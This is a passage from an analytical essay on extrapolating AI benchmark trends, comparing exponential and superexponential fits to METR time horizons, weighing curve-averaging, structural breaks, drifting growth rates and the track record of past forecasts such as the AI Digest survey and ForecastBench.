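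METR's data allow a rough estimate of d for shorter tasks. The horizon doubled about every 200 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and about every 151 days between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If each doubling took a constant fraction d of the time the previous one took, d would be about 0.96. The next doubling would take about 128 days, and the horizon would become infinite in early 2034.

With a d of 0.92 and the same next doubling, that date would be in spring 2030. The estimate of 0.96 is very uncertain. It combines two sets of tasks, and a single change to a faster exponential would explain the two doubling times just as well.

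AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the effect within a larger model that includes AI speeding up AI research. In that model, d applies to the computing power and algorithmic progress that each doubling requires, not directly to calendar time. With one forecaster's settings, changing the superexponential trend to an exponential moves the forecast for full automation of coding about five years later, to 2034. An exponential with the more recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030.

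The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that the recent speed-up was the start of superexponential growth. Other benchmarks also sped up, although there is no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth on them. He thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, was a more likely cause. Companies cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their computing power for training.

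A METR researcher accepts that time horizons will probably grow superexponentially at some point, but is sceptical of precise dates. According to METR, changing the parameter d alone can move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### Averaging over the curves

A forecaster who cannot choose between the curves can give each one a probability. The probability of reaching a horizon by a given date is then the average of the probabilities under the individual curves, weighted by the probability given to each curve.

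Averaging the dates themselves is a mistake. On average, the linear trend in the Bayesian reanalysis reaches a 125-year horizon in July 2032, and the quadratic reaches it in December 2029. The midpoint, around the end of March 2031, falls before the linear trend's 95% interval begins. Someone who believes that one of the two curves is right should expect an arrival near one of the two dates rather than treat the midpoint as the most likely date.

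The table applies different weights to the reanalysis's forecasts for a 125-year horizon and combines them. The probabilities are approximate because they assume a bell-shaped distribution around each average date, with a different width on each side to match the published interval. The saturating curve counts as never reaching the horizon.

| Weights | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
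| Linear only | Under 1% | 99% |
| Linear, power law and quadratic equally | 49% | Over 99% |
| All four equally | 37% | 75% |
| Power law and quadratic equally | 74% | Over 99% |

With equal weights on all four curves, the median date is around January 2032, about six months before the linear trend's average date, but the range is far wider. The chance of reaching the horizon by the end of 2030 rises from almost zero to more than a third, and there is a 25% chance of never reaching it, so a 95% interval for the date has no upper end.

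These results depend heavily on the weights given to the curves. A forecaster would normally start with prior weights and raise those of the curves that predict the data better, but these curves perform almost equally well, so the final weights stay close to the prior ones. Giving all four curves equal weight is also a judgement. It puts half the weight on the two accelerating curves, and adding a third accelerating curve would raise their share to 60% without any new evidence.

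The original forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic shows how the target changes the effect of averaging. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon required for a superhuman coder was 1.5 months, and Lifland's was 10 years. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, their three growth assumptions give these times, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

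| Each doubling takes | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 29 | 37 |
| The same time | 45 | 73 |
| 10% more time than the last | 71 | 168 |

In the superexponential case, going from a horizon of 1.5 months to one of 10 years takes only eight months, so it hardly matters which threshold is right. In the subexponential case, it takes eight years. With Lifland's weights, the probability of having reached the 10-year horizon is 45% after 37 months and doesn't rise again for another three years. He smooths out these jumps in his full forecast by also varying the doubling time and the threshold.

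The mean horizon across curves is also a poor summary, because one curve can dominate it. With equal weights on the five curves in the earlier example, the mean after three years is about 13,000 hours, and the curve with a singularity contributes almost 90% of it. The median is 2,190 hours. After the singularity date, the mean is infinite even if that curve has a weight of only 1%.

The choice of curve matters much less for forecasts up to a year ahead. The five curves in that example range from 20 to 34 hours after one year, whereas the one-year GBM forecast from five METR models had a 95% interval of 1.7 to 470 hours. A forecaster could use an exponential over that period without losing much accuracy, even if the true curve were one of the others.

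## Changes in the growth rate and the record of past extrapolations

The choice of curve matters little over a year, but an exponential forecast still depends on the period of past data used to estimate its growth rate. The table shows forecasts using each of the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes on 24 November 2025.

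| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Date of a one-month horizon (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | February 2027 |

All three windows include the newest models, so a single speed-up in 2024 could produce the whole pattern. The longer windows would mix the new rate with the old one. The 2019 figure also combines two sets of tasks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the larger set.

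The shortest window is the least certain, and METR gives no interval for it. On the older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, so changing the tasks and, to a small extent, the models shortened it by almost a fifth. Recent horizons depend heavily on long tasks, but METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

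### Long windows and recent windows

A long window averages out more noise, while a recent one contains less outdated information. Suppose a series follows GBM for T years and its log drift changed once, c years before the end. The last c years give an unbiased estimate of the current drift with a standard error of σ/√c. The whole series has a smaller standard error, σ/√T, but its estimate is partly an average of the old drift. Comparing the average squared errors shows that the whole series is better if the change in drift is smaller than:

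σ√(1/c + 1/(T − c))

This is also the standard error of the difference between the growth rates measured before and after the change. It is 0.46 with a volatility of 0.5, seven years of data and a change 1.5 years before the end. If the doubling time shortened from 200 days to 170, the log drift rose by only 0.22, so the forecaster should keep the old data. If it shortened to 100 days, the drift rose by 1.27, and using only the recent window is much better.

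The rule assumes that the forecaster knows when the rate changed. Analysts often pick the date after looking at the data, which exaggerates the change. Any noisy series has stretches that happen to rise quickly, and a search for the date that best fits a change in rate will find them. For a date fixed in advance, a difference of about 2 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. Donald Andrews showed in 1993 that the threshold rises to about 3 standard errors if the analyst searches the middle 70% of a long series for the date.

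*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how reliably a break detector can identify accelerations in AI capabilities. The detector fits two connected straight lines to the capability scores of frontier models, estimates where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second line is sufficiently steeper. On artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. It detected twofold accelerations within two to three months under moderate noise. The paper recommends treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

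A better test of a suspected break uses only data that arrived after the break was suspected. In its first paper, METR suspected a speed-up in 2024 but had little confidence in it because there were so few models. An early version of the paper put growth in 2023–2025 within 11% of the 2019–2025 rate. The later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which adds o3, puts growth in 2023–2025 about 20% above the 2019–2025 rate.

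Later models support a speed-up, but probably a smaller one than the 2024 window suggests. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 158 days, and from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, every 115 days. Starting instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score was below the trend, shortens these figures to 113 and 97 days. All four doubling times are shorter than the long-run 196.5 days and longer than the 2024 window's 88.6 days.

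The spread among them shows how noisy a window of under a year is. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, and the essay describes it as obviously more capable, yet METR's intervals for the two models overlap substantially.

A forecaster who uses a short window can also mistake a one-time jump for a faster growth rate. Suppose the log drift is constant at 1.25 a year, which gives a doubling time of 203 days, and a new training method multiplies the horizon by 2.5 once. Over a 1.5-year window that includes the jump, the estimated doubling time is 136 days. Under GBM, the latest score already includes the jump, so the forecaster should start from that score and use the old drift.

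Whether the 2024 speed-up will last therefore depends on its cause. METR's paper suggests that developers may have gained a one-time boost from training models to act as agents, which take many steps in sequence, although it considers a lasting increase more likely. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, as the expansion of reinforcement learning reaches the limit that Kokotajlo described. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, makes a similar point about a more recent jump on agentic tasks. The jump was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers could not sustain.

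### The speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI draws on many more benchmarks than the time horizon, and its growth sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90% acceleration and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

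The size of the speed-up depends on where the earlier period starts. Epoch AI's scores rose from 127.25 for GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April 2024 to 153.99 for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. The table compares this rate with the growth rate up to GPT-4 Turbo from each of four possible starting models, using only the first and last scores of each period.

| Start of the earlier period | Points a year until April 2024 | Later rate as a multiple |
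|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 8 December 2021 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| GLaM, 13 December 2021 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5, 15 March 2022 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 1.4 | 12 |

Gopher and GLaM, two of Google's early language models, came out five days apart, but using one instead of the other as the starting model changes the multiple from 1.7 to 2.1. Their scores are also very imprecise. GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116, and Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023. Epoch AI got its figure of 90% by fitting a trend to many models, so it is more stable than the estimates from these pairs, but it relies on the same early scores. Growth was faster after April 2024 with every starting model, so the data support a speed-up more strongly than any particular estimate of its size.

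Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter method, comparing eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves were a straight line, a line with a possible break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smoothly accelerating curves.

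Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series and predicted the later scores. It then added one observation, refitted the curve and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months. To find out which curves were nearly as good as the best one, Epoch AI removed individual observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checked whether the ranking changed. In some versions of the analysis, it also interpolated scores between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

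Progress accelerated on three of the four measures, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across them. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 could not have defined the two groups before reasoning models existed.

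WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no external tools, and developers have not been training them for these conditions. The index may also have missed a real speed-up, since it contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A forecaster should therefore hesitate to apply the faster rate to other kinds of work.

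### A growth rate that wanders

A structural break assumes that the rate changed once and then stayed constant. The drift may instead change a little all the time. Markov gives a model of this for asset prices, which one can apply to x, the logarithm of a benchmark measure:

dx = ν dt + σ dW

dν = η dB

W and B are independent Brownian motions. The first equation is GBM in logarithms, and in the second the log drift ν follows its own random walk. The parameter η is the standard deviation of the change in the drift over one year. If the log drift is now 1.67 (a doubling time of 151 days) and η is 0.25, the doubling time a year from now has about a two-thirds chance of being between 132 and 178 days.

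The variance of a forecast of the logarithm τ years ahead is:

σ²τ + s²τ² + η²τ³/3

The first two terms come from new shocks and from error in the estimate of today's drift, which has standard error s. If s is σ/√T, these terms match the formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on technology costs.

The third term comes from future changes in the drift. A change that happens u years from now affects growth for the remaining τ − u years, so earlier changes have a larger effect. Integrating η²(τ − u)² from now (u = 0) to the forecast date (u = τ) gives η²τ³/3.

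A wandering drift also makes old data less useful, which raises s. If the forecaster estimates today's drift from the average growth over the last L years, the average squared error is:

σ²/L + η²L/3

As the window gets longer, the first term (noise) shrinks and the second (staleness) grows. Their sum is smallest when L is √3 × σ/η. The next table gives the typical error in the log drift for three windows, with a volatility of 0.5.

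| Window | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 7 years | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The best window is almost nine years if η is 0.1, but only 1.7 years if η is 0.5. If η is 0.25, windows starting in 2019 and 2024 would be about equally accurate, and one starting between those years would be more accurate than either. These figures leave out measurement error, which would make the best window longer.

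The effect of η on forecasts is small at first but becomes very large as the horizon lengthens. The table below shows the factor by which one divides and multiplies the median to get the 95% interval, again with a volatility of 0.5 and the drift estimated from a three-year window.

| Years ahead | η = 0 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 22 |
| 5 | 36 | 210 | 6,400 |

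A forecaster would therefore like to know η, but a short series contains almost no information about it. A changing drift makes growth differ between periods, but so do ordinary shocks. If one splits a series of T years into halves, the difference between their growth rates has a variance of 4σ²/T from shocks plus η²T/3 from the changing drift. Over 2.7 years with a volatility of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.61 if η is zero and 0.77 if η is 0.5, and these are too close to distinguish from one observed difference.

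Across the five METR models used in earlier examples, the log horizon grew by 1.46 a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 2.24 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. If the drift were constant and the volatility were 0.5, the difference of 0.78 would be only 1.15 standard errors, so the data are consistent with either a constant or a changing drift.

η therefore has to come mainly from other series or judgement. For technology costs, longer windows improved the forecasts about as much as a constant drift would imply, which suggests a small η. AI developers have changed their training methods considerably within a few years, so a larger η seems more reasonable for AI benchmarks.

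### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts can miss because of a change in the growth rate, noise, a ceiling on the score, or poor judgement by forecasters who did not follow a trend. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish these causes. On a log scale, a wrong growth rate makes the gap between forecast and outcome widen steadily, while a starting score that was too low produces a constant gap from the start.

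METR's time horizons are the clearest case. The table extrapolates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes on 24 February 2025 using two doubling times from METR's paper, 207 days for the long-run trend and 143 days for 2024 models. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Days later | Forecast at 207 days | Forecast at 143 days | Measured | Measured ÷ 207-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 | 77 | 121 | 1.7 |
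| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 | 133 | 214 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 | 225 | 320 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 | 321 | 719 | 3.8 |

This is a reconstruction, not a forecast that METR published in March 2025. The 207-day doubling time comes from the later version of the paper, whose data include o3, and the horizons come from the larger set of tasks. But the size of the miss agrees with METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), which puts growth in the nine months after the paper at about sixfold, whereas a 207-day doubling time implies 2.5-fold.

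By 5 February 2026, the forecast of 191 minutes was too low by a factor of almost four. Much of that gap already existed after 51 days, which suggests that it came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low starting score rather than from faster growth. The gap hardly widened between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, then almost doubled with Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding the public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

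Starting from the smoothed estimate of 77 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ending at 7 hours 11 minutes allows for both problems and gives a doubling time of 139 days. That is still well below 207 days, so a faster growth rate probably explains part of the extrapolation's error.

The strength of the evidence for a change in the growth rate depends on the noise model. The paper's 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, implies a time horizon of 163 to 254 minutes in February 2026. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, which is above that range. But the paper's interval does not account for future shocks. With a volatility of 0.5 and METR's measurement errors for the first and last models, the extrapolation misses by about 1.5 standard deviations. If the growth rate had not changed, a miss at least that large in either direction would happen about 13% of the time.

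METR also warned in its paper that its range of dates for a one-month horizon, centred on mid-2029, did not account for future changes in the trend. It named such changes, and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, as the main sources of uncertainty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* isolates a change in the trend more cleanly with a hindcast. It fits a straight line to the capability scores available at the start of September 2024 and extends it over the following year. The line slightly underestimated progress, and every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. The cutoff was deliberately set just before reasoning models appeared, and the paper calls it "maximally pessimistic". A modest error under those conditions is encouraging, but one hand-picked date cannot show how often such changes happen.

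#### Forecasts by people

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of the year. A review by Epoch AI compares the 421 participants' median forecasts with the actual scores. The table's last column gives the actual score minus the median forecast on the logit scale, which accounts for the ceiling at 100%.

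| Benchmark | Starting score, after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

The biggest miss was on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks. The forecast implied that the odds of success would triple, but they rose more than eightfold. Participants' judgement seems to have been the main cause. A few dozen participants explained their forecasts. Some expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend, while others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. A forecast from a trend fitted to past scores might also have been too low, but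 this error is not evidence against trend extrapolation, because many participants did not use it.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. In percentage points, the error is much smaller than the one on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, but in logits the two are about equal. Some participants expected scores to rise quickly until the benchmark saturated at around 90%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held scores down to 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. However, all the models Epoch AI had tested solved only 87% of the problems between them, so the median forecast could come true only if a single model did better than all of them combined.

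Some participants forecast RE-Bench scores above the highest possible average on its seven machine-learning tasks, which is about 1.82. The median forecast was close to the final score, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because the final score covers only five of the seven tasks and the strongest models at the end of the year had no score.

The same survey asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is not a benchmark but has no ceiling and grows by percentages. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. On a log scale, the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the error, and faster growth than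 expected (about 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold) accounts for the rest.

#### A projection that is coming due

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI models on their predictions of real events. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger projected in *How well can large language models predict the future?* when the best models would match superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The paper measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The paper extended a linear trend of 0.016 improvement a year and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

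The starting level also matters. If scores had improved by 0.016 a year from GPT-4.5's score in February 2025, they would have reached parity around May 2026. The fitted line reaches parity six months later, evidently because it gave a worse score for February 2025 than GPT-4.5's. A straight line is also an odd choice for an error score, which cannot fall below zero. If the error instead falls by a constant percentage each year, at the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, parity comes in late October 2026, about four months later than with a straight line through the same two points.

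It will be difficult to judge whether the projection came true. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so the comparison between them relies on other models that link the two sets of questions. GPT-4.5 also had access to prediction-market prices for some of the questions, and its answers to those correlated with the prices at 0.994. Without market prices or tools, models improved more than twice as fast on market questions, by 0.036 a year. ForecastBench has also since changed its scale to what Epoch AI describes as an index from 0 to 100%, where higher is better, so one cannot compare new scores directly with the 2025 line.

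The newest evidence of a changed rate is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that ratio, extrapolating Anthropic's earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the gain that followed (36% to 67% across METR's interval). Outsiders cannot check the estimate against public scores. Globaia, a website that summarises the investigation, reports that METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.
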